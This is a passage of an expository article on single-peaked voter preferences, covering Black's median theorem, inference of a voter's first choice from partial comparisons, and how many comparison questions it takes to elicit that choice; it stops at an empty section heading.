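# Single-Peaked Preferences as a Constraint on Uncertainty about Voters

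## What are single-peaked preferences, and what did Black prove?

Preferences are single-peaked when the alternatives have a natural order, such as tax rates from low to high or parties from left to right, and each voter has a favourite and likes the other alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, built a theory of committees on such preferences in a 1948 article and a 1958 book. He proved that if every member of a committee has single-peaked preferences over the same order, and the number of members is odd, then the middle member's favourite can defeat every other alternative by majority vote. The middle member is the one in the centre when members are lined up by their favourites.

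Black started from the members' preferences and worked out what the committee would choose. Later researchers used his assumption to reason about preferences that are only partly known. A pollster or party strategist often doesn't know a voter's first choice, and may know only that she likes one candidate better than another. If her preferences are single-peaked and the pollster knows the order of the candidates, he can use even one such comparison to rule out some first choices.

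### Majorities that go in circles

Voters choose from a finite set of alternatives, such as candidates, motions before a committee or values of some quantity. Each voter has a ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. An alternative x beats y by majority if more voters prefer x to y than prefer y to x. An alternative that beats every other is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied voting in eighteenth-century France. There is at most one Condorcet winner, since two would have to beat each other.

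There may also be no alternative that beats every other in a majority vote. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give the standard example in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*. One voter ranks three alternatives a, b, c, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so whatever the group picks, a majority would prefer something else. Condorcet noticed in 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Elkind and colleagues regard such cycles as the main source of paradoxes in voting. One way to avoid them is to look for situations in which voters' rankings cannot combine to form a cycle, and Black found the first and most famous of these.

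### The definition

Fix an axis, meaning one left-to-right order of the alternatives that all voters share. A voter's peak is her first choice (Black's word was "optimum"). Her ranking is single-peaked on the axis if it meets this condition:

*For any two alternatives x and y, if y lies between her peak and x, then she prefers y to x.*

The name "single-peaked" describes the shape of a graph of a voter's preferences. When the alternatives are placed along the bottom in axis order and the graph shows how much the voter likes each one, the curve rises to her favourite and falls from there on.

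The condition applies only to alternatives on the same side of the peak. A committee member who wants a school-leaving age of 16 must prefer 17 to 18, and 15 to 14, but she can rank 15 and 18 in either order. The preference curve can be steeper on one side than the other, so two voters with the same peak may disagree about every pair of alternatives on opposite sides of it, as Miller (2014) points out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*.

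Suppose five candidates, A, B, C, D and E, stand in that order from left to right. The ranking C, D, B, A, E is single-peaked. Its peak is C, and on each side of C the nearer candidate ranks higher, with B above A on the left and D above E on the right. The ranking B, D, C, A, E is not single-peaked, because its peak is B and it puts D above C even though C lies between B and D. Swapping C and D would make it single-peaked.

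A quicker check uses three alternatives at a time and does not require finding the peak. In *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the condition is that if y lies between x and z and a voter prefers x to y, then she prefers y to z. In other words, she never ranks the middle one of the three last. The ranking B, D, C, A, E fails on B, C and D because C is in the middle but ranked below both others.

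The check and the definition are equivalent. Suppose a voter's ranking is single-peaked, y lies between x and z, and she prefers x to y. If her peak were at y or on z's side of y, she would prefer y to x, so her peak must be on x's side. Then y lies between her peak and z, so she prefers y to z. Conversely, suppose her ranking passes the check for every three alternatives, and let x be her peak. She prefers x to any other alternative y, so by the check she prefers y to every z beyond y, as the definition requires.

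Single-peakedness also means that a voter's top candidates, however many we count, form an unbroken stretch of the axis. The ranking C, D, B, A, E gives C, then C to D, then B to D, then A to D, then the whole axis. A candidate in a gap would rank below someone on her left and someone on her right, which the three-alternative check forbids. Miller states the same property for a continuous line, where the points that a voter prefers to any given point form a single segment.

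We can count the single-peaked rankings by filling in each one from the bottom. Last place must go to one end of the axis, A or E. Next-to-last place must go to one end of what remains, and so on until only the peak is left. That makes four choices between two options, so 16 of the 120 rankings of five candidates are single-peaked. With m candidates, 2^(m−1) of the m! rankings are. Of the 16, one has its peak at A, four at B, six at C, four at D and one at E. Only one has its peak at A because all the other candidates lie on the same side of A, so a voter whose favourite is A must rank them in the order A, B, C, D, E.

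All of this depends on voters sharing an axis. Any single ranking is single-peaked on some axis, such as the one that lists the alternatives in that voter's order of preference. Elkind and colleagues call a profile, the list of all voters' rankings, single-peaked when one axis fits every voter. No axis fits the three voters in the cycle above. One of them ranks a last, another b and another c, so whichever alternative goes in the middle, somebody ranks it last.

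### The median peak beats every rival

List the voters' peaks in axis order, counting repeats, and take the middle one. This is the median peak. Black's theorem holds that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same axis, the median peak is the Condorcet winner. The proof, which Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the 1948 article, reconstructs, is short:

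1. Call the number of voters n and number them by their peaks, from left to right. The median peak, M, belongs to voter (n+1)/2.
2. Take any rival y to the left of M. Voter (n+1)/2 and everyone numbered after her have their peaks at M or to its right. There are (n+1)/2 of them, which is a majority.
3. For each of these voters, M either is her peak or lies between her peak and y. In both cases she prefers M to y, so M beats y.
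4. If y is to the right of M, the same argument works with voter (n+1)/2 and everyone numbered before her.

Here are five voters whose rankings are all single-peaked on the axis A, B, C, D, E:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | A |
| 3 | C, D, E, B, A | C |
| 4 | D, C, B, E, A | D |
| 5 | E, D, C, B, A | E |

The median peak is C. It beats A and B by three votes to two, with the support of voters 3, 4 and 5. It beats D by three to two, with the support of voters 1, 2 and 3, and E by four to one. A has the most first choices and would win if people voted only for their favourite, but it loses to each of the other four in two-way votes.

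The proof uses only the positions of the peaks. If voter 4 moved E above B and C, C would still win. Vlek lists among the theorem's consequences that the shape of the curves has no influence. Someone who knew only the five voters' first choices and that their preferences were single-peaked could name the Condorcet winner.

The voters' peaks do not determine the outcome of every pairwise vote, however. In the table, B beats E by three votes to two, even though voter 3, whose peak is the median, prefers E to B. The median voter's ranking can therefore differ from the majority's. Single-peakedness is enough for Black's theorem, but Miller shows that the two rankings match under a stronger assumption, Euclidean preferences. Under this assumption, voters and alternatives have numerical positions on a line, and each voter ranks the alternatives by distance from her own position.

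Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, with the labels chosen so that y lies between x and z on the axis. By the three-alternative check, every voter who prefers x to y also prefers y to z, and therefore x to z. A majority prefers x to y, so a majority also prefers x to z, which contradicts z beating x. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so majority preference gives a complete and consistent ranking. For the five voters in the table, that ranking is C, D, B, E, A.

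Black's result also bears on dishonest voting. Elkind and colleagues cite Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, who proved in the 1970s that with three or more alternatives and no limits on preferences, voters can manipulate any non-trivial voting rule by misreporting what they want. But if preferences are single-peaked, voters can't manipulate a rule that asks for their peaks and elects the median one. A voter whose peak is to the left of the median can change the result only by claiming a peak to the right of it, and that can only move the result further from her own peak.

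With an even number of voters there are two middle peaks. If they coincide, that alternative is still the Condorcet winner. If they differ, the two alternatives tie, because the half of the voters whose peaks are at the left one or further left prefer it, and the other half prefer the right one. If voter 1 is removed from the table, for example, C and D tie two to two, though each beats A, B and E. Miller explains that, in general, no alternative from one middle peak to the other loses to any alternative, but none is a Condorcet winner. In Vlek's account of the 1948 article, the committee's chair breaks the tie.

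### The article of 1948 and the book of 1958

Black published the theorem in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-Making*, in the *Journal of Political Economy*. According to Vlek's summary, the article describes a committee that puts every motion to a vote against every other to find the one "which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority". Black first proved the median result for single-peaked curves. For curves of other shapes, he then set out the votes in a matrix and found that there may be no winning motion, an outcome he called "by no means exceptional".

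Black said only that he expected single-peaked curves "in some important practical problems", such as choosing a numerical quantity. Vlek asks whether the idea applies to candidates as well as motions. How often real voters have single-peaked preferences is an empirical question.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow discovered the same restriction independently and published it in *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951. In *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, Igersheim (2025) uses the papers of Black and two of his American supporters to reconstruct the dispute that followed over who discovered it first. Arrow's book overshadowed Black's work, and Black was recognized only later as a founder of public choice, the economic study of politics.

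In the preface to his 1958 book, *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, Black (1987, a later printing) recalls that he tried and failed to publish a version of the first part in 1947, after which some of its chapters came out as articles. At that time he did not know that the theory had a history. He added most of the second part later, and it covers earlier writers including Borda, Condorcet, Laplace and Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll).

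The first part of *The Theory of Committees and Elections* goes well beyond the article. Chapter IV covers single-peaked curves under simple majority voting, chapter V covers other shapes, including curves with a flat top, and chapter VII covers cyclical majorities. Other chapters cover methods of election, proportional representation and special majorities. Black also proposes a voting rule for the cases that the theorem does not cover. *A characterization of black's voting rule* (Barberà and Bossert, 2025) describes the rule as electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise using the Borda count, which gives each alternative points according to its place in every voter's ranking.

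Judging by their titles, two chapters address problems related to, but different from, uncertainty about a voter's preferences. Chapter VIII appears to cover ordinary committee procedure when members' scales of valuation may have gaps. The title describes gaps in the members' own valuations, whereas an observer may be ignorant of valuations that are complete. Chapter XV takes up a "converse problem", finding a group of rankings to match a given table of votes. It starts from the votes of a whole committee, whereas a pollster trying to infer one voter's first choice starts from part of that voter's ranking.

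In the 1948 article, Black takes the members' preferences as given. Each member has a definite ranking of the motions and, when two motions come to a vote, "votes in accordance with his valuation". Black derives the votes from the preferences and the decision from the votes. Later work uses his assumption of single-peakedness to reason in the opposite direction, from a few of a voter's known comparisons back to her peak.

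## What does the order of candidates reveal about an unknown first choice?

The order of the candidates alone reveals nothing about a voter's first choice. For any candidate, the ranking that puts them first, then everyone to their left from nearest to furthest, then everyone to their right from nearest to furthest, is single-peaked. With five candidates, knowing the axis rules out 104 of the 120 possible rankings but none of the five possible first choices. Elkind and colleagues call a set of rankings "minimally rich" if every candidate comes first in at least one of them, and the set of all single-peaked rankings on any axis has this property.

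The axis becomes useful when the pollster also knows some of the voter's preferences. A declared comparison is a known fact of the form "this voter prefers x to y". Her possible peaks are the candidates who could still be her first choice, given the axis and her declared comparisons. We assume the voter has a complete single-peaked ranking, of which the pollster knows only a part. In *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019) distinguish two reasons why a ranking may be only partly known: the voter may be unable or unwilling to give all of it, or she could give it but nobody has collected it yet. The reasoning below is the same in both cases.

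### What one comparison rules out

Suppose x stands to the left of y and a voter prefers x to y. Her peak can't be y, because she likes x better. It can't be to the right of y either, because y would then lie between her peak and x, and she would prefer y to x. This gives the basic rule:

*If a voter prefers x to y and x is to the left of y, then her peak is to the left of y. If x is to the right of y, then her peak is to the right of y.*

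If a voter prefers x to y, her peak cannot be y or any candidate beyond y as seen from x. It could be any other candidate. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, lists the three situations in which a voter prefers x to y: x is her peak, x is closer to her peak than y is, or x and y are on opposite sides of her peak. In the third situation, her peak is one of the candidates between x and y, and single-peakedness lets her rank x and y in either order.

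The cut-off is therefore at the losing candidate, not halfway between the two. Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, gives the example of a house buyer who has an ideal price and likes prices less the further they are from it in either direction. If she prefers paying 300,000 to paying 400,000, her ideal price is below 400,000, but it could still be 390,000 if that is nearly all she can afford and she hates going over. We could conclude that her ideal is nearer to 300,000 only if we knew that she dislikes a price above her ideal as much as one equally far below it.

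If the pollster doesn't know the axis, a single comparison rules out only the losing candidate as the voter's first choice, or peak. If he knows the axis, he may be able to rule out more, depending on where the two candidates stand. On the axis A, B, C, D, E, a voter who prefers A to B must have her peak at A, so one answer rules out four candidates and fixes her whole ranking. If she prefers A to E, the pollster can rule out only E, as he could without the axis. In general, if x is in position i from the left and y is in a later position j, then "x over y" leaves j − 1 possible peaks and "y over x" leaves m − i, where m is the number of candidates. The candidates between x and y remain possible peaks after either answer.

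If candidate C is immediately to the left of candidate D on the axis, a voter who prefers C to D has her peak at C or further left, and one who prefers D to C has it at D or further right. Conitzer's method of finding a peak with few questions relies on this.

One comparison can also settle others. If a voter prefers B to D, her peak is A, B or C, so she must prefer C to D and D to E. Since she prefers both B and C to D, she must also prefer them to E. The pollster has learned five of the ten comparisons among five candidates from one answer.

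### A worked example

A pollster knows the axis A, B, C, D, E and learns in turn that a voter prefers B to D, C to A, and C to B. The table shows what he can conclude at each stage, with and without the axis.

| Declared so far | Possible peaks with the axis | Rankings left with the axis | Possible peaks without it | Rankings left without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C, D, E | 16 | A, B, C, D, E | 120 |
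| B over D | A, B, C | 8 | A, B, C, E | 60 |
| Also C over A | B, C | 6 | B, C, E | 30 |
| Also C over B | C | 3 | C, E | 15 |

When D loses to B, which is on its left, the rule removes D and E. When A loses to C, which is on its right, the rule removes only A, because no candidate is further left. The last comparison removes B, so only C remains.

None of the three comparisons includes E, so without the axis the pollster can't exclude E until he learns that the voter prefers somebody else to E. The axis lets him exclude E after the first comparison.

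*Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (Calver, Pallan and colleagues, 2026) lists all 16 single-peaked rankings of five candidates, so we can use it to check the counts we got from the axis. Eight of the rankings put B above D: one has its peak at A, four at B and three at C. Learning "C over A" removes two of them, ABCDE and BACDE. B is still a possible peak, but with three rankings instead of four. Learning "C over B" then leaves only CBADE, CBDAE and CBDEA. The pollster now knows the voter's first and second choices, but not where she ranks A relative to D and E.

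Without the axis, the three comparisons put C above A and B, and B above D. That leaves three orders for A, B, C and D, since A can go anywhere below C. E can go in any of five places in each of these, which makes 15 rankings.

### Several comparisons leave an unbroken run

Each declared comparison removes a stretch of candidates from one end of the axis. However many comparisons a voter declares, the candidates who remain therefore form an unbroken run. To find it, the pollster needs two candidates:

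- The right-hand limit is the leftmost candidate who has lost to someone further left.
- The left-hand limit is the rightmost candidate who has lost to someone further right.

The run consists of the candidates strictly between the two limits. If one side has no limit, the run extends to that end of the axis. If a voter prefers x to y and y to z, the pollster should also count her as preferring x to z, even if she has never compared them directly.

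The rule shows that no candidate outside the run can be the peak, but it doesn't show that every candidate inside the run can be. Walsh states that any candidate between a voter's leftmost and rightmost possible peaks can be her peak, and he uses this to work out who can win an election. He gives no proof, but there is a short one.

A completion is a full ranking that agrees with everything the voter has declared. Assume that her declarations fit the axis, meaning that at least one completion is single-peaked on it. Then every candidate in the run is a possible peak:

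1. Nobody in the run has lost a declared comparison. A candidate who had lost to someone further left would be at the right-hand limit or beyond it, and one who had lost to someone further right would be at the left-hand limit or beyond it.
2. Take any single-peaked completion. By the basic rule, its peak is somewhere in the run.
3. Pick any candidate p in the run. Move the whole run to the top of the ranking, with p first and the rest of the run below p in any order that is single-peaked on the run. Leave everyone else in the same order as before.
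4. The new ranking still agrees with the declarations. Candidates in the run have lost to nobody, so moving them up contradicts nothing, and the others have kept their order.
5. The new ranking is also single-peaked. Within the run, preference falls away from p on both sides. Outside the run, the old ranking already put nearer candidates above further ones on each side, because its peak was in the run.

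So p is the peak of a single-peaked completion. Since p could be any candidate in the run, the possible peaks are exactly the candidates in the run.

The proof also shows that the declarations reveal little about the candidates who remain. The voter can't have declared a preference between two possible peaks, because the less preferred one could not be the peak. If k candidates remain, they can fill the top k places in any of the 2^(k−1) orders that are single-peaked on the run. To choose among the candidates, the pollster must ask another question or have some idea of how likely each one is to be the first choice.

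### Declarations that no single-peaked ranking fits

The proof assumes that the declarations fit the axis, but sometimes they don't. For example, suppose the candidates stand in the order v, w, x, y, z, and a voter declares that they prefer v to y and z to w. The first preference rules out y and z as the voter's first choice, and the second rules out v and w. Only x is left, and the voter has not declared a preference for anyone over x.

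Yet x can't be her peak. Every single-peaked ranking puts one end of the axis last, in this case v or z. This voter can't rank v last because she prefers it to y, and she can't rank z last because she prefers it to w. No single-peaked ranking agrees with her declarations, so she has no possible peaks. The declarations conflict only with the axis and not with each other, since the ranking v, y, z, w, x agrees with both.

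Fitzsimmons and Lackner give an exact test for such conflicts. They prove that a voter's declarations, including those that follow by chaining, fit an axis if and only if they contain neither of two patterns:

- In a v-valley, a candidate has lost both to someone further left and to someone further right.
- In a u-valley, two different candidates stand between the same outer pair. One has lost to the outer candidate on the left, and the other has lost to the outer candidate on the right.

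A v-valley breaks the condition that a voter never ranks the middle one of three candidates last. The example with v and z is a u-valley whose inner candidates are w and y. It leads to a v-valley however the voter ranks those two. If she prefers y to w, then she also prefers v to w, so w is below both v and z. If she prefers w to y, then y is below both v and z.

Sometimes a voter's comparisons can be shown to conflict with single-peakedness only by combining them. Suppose the axis is A, B, C, D, E, and a voter prefers A to D and D to B. If each comparison is considered separately, C seems to be a possible peak. But together they imply that she prefers A to B, so she ranks B below a candidate on each side of it, which no single-peaked ranking allows.

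To show that declarations without these patterns fit the axis, Fitzsimmons and Lackner complete the ranking from the bottom up. At each step, the rightmost remaining candidate takes the lowest free place unless the voter has declared that she prefers it to another remaining candidate, in which case the leftmost remaining candidate takes that place. The ranking is single-peaked because each place goes to a candidate at one end of those remaining. The method could fail only if the voter had declared that she prefers each of the two end candidates to another remaining candidate, and then her declarations would contain a v-valley or a u-valley.

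The test is practical for a computer because the number of steps needed to check every group of four candidates for each voter grows with the fourth power of the number of candidates. If a voter's declarations fail the test, the pollster has made a mistake, such as recording an answer wrongly or assuming that her preferences are single-peaked on the axis he is using when they are not.

### Counting the rankings behind each possible peak

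The worked example began with 16 single-peaked rankings, of which one has its peak at A, four at B, six at C, four at D and one at E. There is a general formula for these numbers. Suppose the peak is in position k from the left among m candidates. There are k − 1 candidates to its left, and they must appear in the ranking in order of nearness. The same is true of the m − k candidates to its right. The only freedom is in how the two sides mix, that is, in which of the m − 1 places below the peak go to candidates from the left. The number of single-peaked rankings with their peak in position k is therefore

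C(m−1, k−1) = (m−1)! / [(k−1)! (m−k)!],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding these up over all k gives 2^(m−1), the total number of single-peaked rankings. With ten candidates the total is 512. Each end of the axis is the peak of only one of these rankings, while each of the two middle candidates is the peak of 126.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections*, extend the calculation to every place in the ranking. For places below first, the number of single-peaked rankings that have the candidate in position j in place i is

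2^(i−2) × [C(m−i, j−1) + C(m−i, j−i)],

where C(a, b) counts as zero if b is negative or larger than a. The formula has two terms because a voter's top i candidates form an unbroken stretch and the one in place i must be at one end of it. The first term covers the cases where that is the left end, and the second covers the right end. The factor 2^(i−2) counts the orders of the i − 1 candidates ranked higher.

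For five candidates, the numbers are:

| Place in the ranking | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The rows for first and second place are identical because swapping a voter's top two candidates always gives another single-peaked ranking. C never ranks lower than third because it has two candidates on each side, and both candidates on at least one side must rank below it. The numbers count rankings, so the pollster can convert them to probabilities this way only if every single-peaked ranking is assumed to be equally likely.

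### What other kinds of evidence imply

A pollster may know where a voter ranks one candidate, or which candidates are her favourites but not how she orders them. The table gives examples for the axis A, B, C, D, E.

| What the pollster knows | Possible peaks | Rankings left out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Her second choice is C | B, D | 6 |
| Her second choice is A | B | 1 |
| Her last choice is E | A, B, C, D | 8 |
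| Her top three are B, C and D, in some order | B, C, D | 8 |
| Her first choice is C | C | 6 |

A voter's second choice is always next to her peak on the axis, as Conitzer points out, because no other candidate can lie between her top two. Knowing her second choice therefore leaves at most two possible peaks, however many candidates there are. If the second choice is at an end of the axis, its only neighbour is the peak.

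If a voter's second choice is C, her possible peaks are B and D, which do not form an unbroken run. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which applies to declared comparisons. A pollster who knows only that C came second can tell that one candidate beat C, but not which one. If he learns that she prefers B to C, he can conclude that B is her peak.

A voter with single-peaked preferences always ranks one end of the axis last, and the other end may still be her first choice. If she ranks E last, the pollster can exclude only E as her first choice, but the number of possible rankings falls from 16 to eight. Those eight are the single-peaked rankings of A, B, C and D with E added at the bottom. If a voter ranks B, C or D last, her preferences are not single-peaked on this axis.

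**Top group.** Some ballots and surveys ask voters for their favourite two or three candidates without asking for an order. If preferences are single-peaked, these candidates form an unbroken run, and *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) defines single-peakedness by this property. Any member of the group could be the peak. The voter prefers each of them to everyone outside the group, so the peak must lie between the nearest outsiders on either side.

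A pollster who knows only some of a voter's top candidates can sometimes infer the rest. If he learns that B and D are among her top three, the third must be C, since otherwise the three would have a gap in the order. Her first choice could still be any of them.

If the pollster knows a voter's first choice, he also knows how she ranks the candidates on each side of it. Only comparisons between candidates on opposite sides stay open. With m candidates and the first choice in position k, there are (k − 1)(m − k) of these. Suppose five candidates are ordered A to E and the voter's first choice is C. Four of the ten comparisons are then open: A with D, A with E, B with D, and B with E. One more answer may settle all four. If she prefers A to D, she must also prefer B to D, because B is nearer to C than A is, and she must prefer both A and B to E, because E is further from C than D is. Her full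 ranking is then C, B, A, D, E. If she prefers D to A, the other three comparisons stay open.

If a voter's first choice is at an end of the axis, single-peakedness determines the rest of the ranking. Farquharson (1966) applied Black's assumption to British politics in *Voters' Preference*, a letter to *The Spectator*. With Labour on the left, the Liberals in the middle and the Conservatives on the right, he expected Conservatives in general to prefer Liberal to Labour. A Liberal supporter could put either of the other two parties second.

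## How many questions does it take to find a voter's first choice or full ranking?

So far the pollster has worked with whatever comparisons he happened to learn. In elicitation, he learns a voter's preferences by asking her questions, so he can choose the most informative comparisons. Each question here asks which of two candidates she prefers. With eight candidates on a known axis, three questions are enough to find her first choice and seven to find her full ranking. Without the axis, the full ranking takes at least 16 questions in the worst case.

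Conitzer presented the main methods at a conference in 2007 and added a faster one, for voters with Euclidean preferences, in the 2009 journal version. He counts questions rather than computing time because a voter may have to think hard to decide which of two options she prefers, and may not want to reveal more than she has to.

### Finding the first choice

When a voter compares two neighbours on the axis, the voter's peak lies on the winner's side, so the pollster can find it by binary search. He asks about the two neighbours in the middle of the axis, discards the losing side, and repeats with the remaining candidates.

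Suppose eight candidates are arranged in order from A to H. The voter ranks them F, E, G, D, H, C, B, A, but the pollster doesn't know this ranking.

1. He asks about D and E. She prefers E, so her peak is E, F, G or H.
2. He asks about F and G. She prefers F, so her peak is E or F.
3. He asks about E and F. She prefers F, so F is her first choice.

Each answer removes about half of the possible peaks, so with m candidates the search takes at most log₂(m) questions, rounded up. That is three questions for eight candidates and ten for a thousand. Without the axis, the pollster would need at least m − 1 questions, or seven for eight candidates and 999 for a thousand, because he can't be sure of the favourite until every other candidate has lost a comparison.

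No other choice of questions has a better worst case, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four possibilities and there are eight possible peaks.

### From the first choice to the full ranking

Once the pollster knows that F is the voter's peak, he can build the rest of her ranking outward from it. Her top candidates always form an unbroken stretch of the axis, so the next candidate in her ranking must be just beyond one end of the stretch he has found, and he can learn which end with one question.

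4. He asks about E and G. She prefers E, which takes second place.
5. He asks about D and G. She prefers G, which takes third place.
6. He asks about D and H. She prefers D, which takes fourth place.
7. He asks about C and H. She prefers H, which takes fifth place.

No candidates are left on the right, so C, B and A must follow in that order. This voter has answered seven questions. A voter whose favourite is A needs only the three search questions, because all the other candidates are on one side of her peak. A voter whose favourite is D and who ranks A and H in the last two places needs nine.

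After finding the voter's first choice, the pollster asks at most one question for each place from second to next-to-last, and none for the last. Conitzer proves that the full ranking of m candidates takes at most m − 2 questions plus log₂(m) rounded up, which is nine for eight candidates.

For unrestricted preferences, finding a voter's full ranking is the same problem as sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Eight candidates have 40,320 possible rankings, and 15 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32,768 of them. Any method therefore needs at least 16 questions in the worst case.

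If the pollster wants the whole ranking and doesn't need the first choice early, he can reduce the nine questions to seven by starting at the bottom. A voter's last choice is always at one end of the axis, so he asks whether the voter prefers A or H and puts the other in last place. He then asks about the two ends of the remaining candidates, fills the next place up, and continues until one candidate is left. This takes exactly m − 1 questions for every voter.

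The question about A and H is a poor one for finding the peak because it rules out only one possibility, but it is ideal for finding the ranking because it rules out half of the 128 single-peaked rankings. The binary search divides the rankings less evenly. Suppose a voter prefers D to E, then C to B, then D to C. Her answers leave 64 rankings, then 56, then 35. Five more answers can distinguish at most 32 rankings, so the pollster may need six more, for a total of nine. If all 128 rankings are equally likely, working outward from the peak takes about eight questions on average, one more than working up from the bottom.

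### Why the number of questions must grow with the number of candidates

Conitzer shows that the number of questions needed to find the full ranking grows at least in proportion to m. This holds even if the pollster already knows a good deal about the voter. Suppose there are seven candidates, ordered A to G, and the pollster knows that she likes D best, then C and E in some order, then B and F in some order, then A and G in some order. All eight rankings that fit this description are single-peaked. The pollster can't infer her preference within one pair from her preferences within the others, so he has to ask about all three pairs. With m candidates arranged in this way, he needs (m − 1)/2 questions.

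There are 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings, and for any question, at least one of the two answers leaves half or more of them possible. Finding the full ranking therefore takes at least m − 1 questions in the worst case. The bottom-up method uses m − 1, so this is the exact minimum.

Conitzer proves that finding only the majority's ranking of the candidates, instead of each voter's, doesn't save many questions in the worst case. With an odd number n of voters and an even number m of candidates, it still takes at least (n + 1)m/4 questions. The proof again uses pairs of candidates whose order is open, and here there are m/2 of them. To be sure which member of a pair the majority prefers, the pollster needs the same answer from (n + 1)/2 voters.

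Finding the Condorcet winner takes far fewer questions than finding every voter's full ranking, because the winner is the median peak and the pollster needs only a binary search for each voter's peak. The winner can be certain before he has asked every voter.

### When voters rank candidates by distance

The pollster can find a full ranking with far fewer questions if preferences are Euclidean and he knows the candidates' numerical positions, even though he doesn't know the voter's. Conitzer suggests that a politician's position could be the percentage of votes she cast for the right-wing side, and a building site's position its distance along a road.

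A voter who ranks by distance prefers the left-hand of two candidates exactly when she is to the left of their midpoint. Every answer therefore places her on one side of a known point. The pollster sorts the midpoints of all pairs and does a binary search on them. Once he knows which two neighbouring midpoints she is between, he knows her answer for every pair, and so her whole ranking.

Conitzer's example has five candidates. Labelled from left to right, they are A at 0.02, B at 0.42, C at 0.46, D at 0.78 and E at 0.92. The ten midpoints are:

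| Pair | Midpoint | Pair | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.22 | B and D | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.24 | C and D | 0.62 |
| A and D | 0.40 | B and E | 0.67 |
| B and C | 0.44 | C and E | 0.69 |
| A and E | 0.47 | D and E | 0.85 |

The voter's position is 0.52.

1. The pollster asks about A and E. She prefers E, so she is to the right of 0.47.
2. He asks about C and D. She prefers C, so she is to the left of 0.62.
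3. He asks about B and D. She prefers B, so she is to the left of 0.60.

No midpoint lies between 0.47 and 0.60, so every voter in that interval has the ranking C, B, D, E, A. The pollster now knows the voter's full ranking without knowing her exact position.

With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 midpoints, and Conitzer shows that searching them takes at most 2⌈log₂(m)⌉ questions. So few are needed because the midpoints divide the line into at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 intervals, each with one ranking. For eight candidates, at most 29 of the 128 single-peaked rankings are possible, and five questions are enough to identify the voter's.

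The table gives the number of questions needed in the worst case. The last row is a minimum that no method can beat.

| What the pollster wants, and what he knows | 8 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, axis known | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| First choice, axis unknown | 7 | 19 | 99 |
| Full ranking, Euclidean with known positions | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Full ranking, axis known, bottom up | 7 | 19 | 99 |
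| Full ranking, axis known, outward from the peak | 9 | 23 | 105 |
| Full ranking, no restriction | 16 | 62 | 525 |

The savings in the Euclidean row depend on a strong assumption. Conitzer describes a voter who wants a project's budget to be as large as possible up to 500, and would rather have no project than go over 500. Her preferences are single-peaked with a peak at 500. They are not Euclidean if the possible budgets are placed at their actual values, since she prefers 0 to 501 although 501 is closer to her peak.

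Sometimes no choice of positions fits every voter's ranking, even when all the rankings are single-peaked. Suppose the axis is A, B, C, D, one voter has the ranking B, C, D, A and another has C, B, A, D. Only the first voter prefers D to A, so the first must be further right than the second. But only the first voter prefers B to C, so the first must also be further left. A pollster who used the midpoint method on voters like these would get at least one ranking wrong, and the answers might not reveal the error.

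Knowing the positions approximately isn't enough either. In another of Conitzer's examples, the pollster knows that the candidates are within one unit of −10 and 10, −20 and 20, −30 and 30, and so on, and that every voter is within one unit of zero. He still can't tell which candidate in each pair is closer to a given voter, so he may have to ask her about all m/2 pairs. The fast search works only if he can calculate the order of the midpoints.

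### What the simulations found

The bounds above describe the worst case, so Conitzer ran two simulations on artificial voters to see how the methods perform on typical rankings. The first used between 1,000 and 100,000 alternatives. In each run, he drew a random axis and two random single-peaked rankings. To draw a ranking, he picked a peak at random, then picked second place at random from the peak's two neighbours, and continued outward in the same way. He then used each method to find the second ranking. Each point on his graph is the average number of questions over five runs.

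The baseline was merge sort, a standard method that splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results. It does not use the axis. Working outward from the peak on a known axis took the fewest questions, and merge sort took the most. A method that is given another voter's ranking but not the axis fell in between, needing roughly 3m questions on average.

When rankings are drawn this way, the outward method usually needs fewer questions than its worst case, because the pollster can stop asking as soon as he reaches one end of the axis. If the peak is three tenths of the way from the left end, and the next candidate is equally likely to come from either side, he reaches that end after ranking about six tenths of the candidates. Averaged over all positions of the peak, he needs about m/2 questions, half the worst-case number. With 100,000 candidates, that is about 50,000 questions on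 average, while any sorting method that ignores the axis needs about 1.5 million in the worst case.

In the second simulation, Conitzer drew positions for the voter and the alternatives at random between 0 and 1. The number of questions grew logarithmically with m under the midpoint method and linearly under the outward method. He also found the outward method "somewhat less predictable", which makes sense because a voter near an end of the line needs few questions and one in the middle needs nearly m. However, the midpoint method would require the computer to store about five billion midpoints for 100,000 alternatives.

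The simulations confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show how well the methods would work on people. The simulated voters never made mistakes or got tired, and their preferences always fit the axis. Few real voters would answer even a hundred questions, so the differences at eight or twenty candidates matter more in practice than those at 100,000.

### Candidates on a tree

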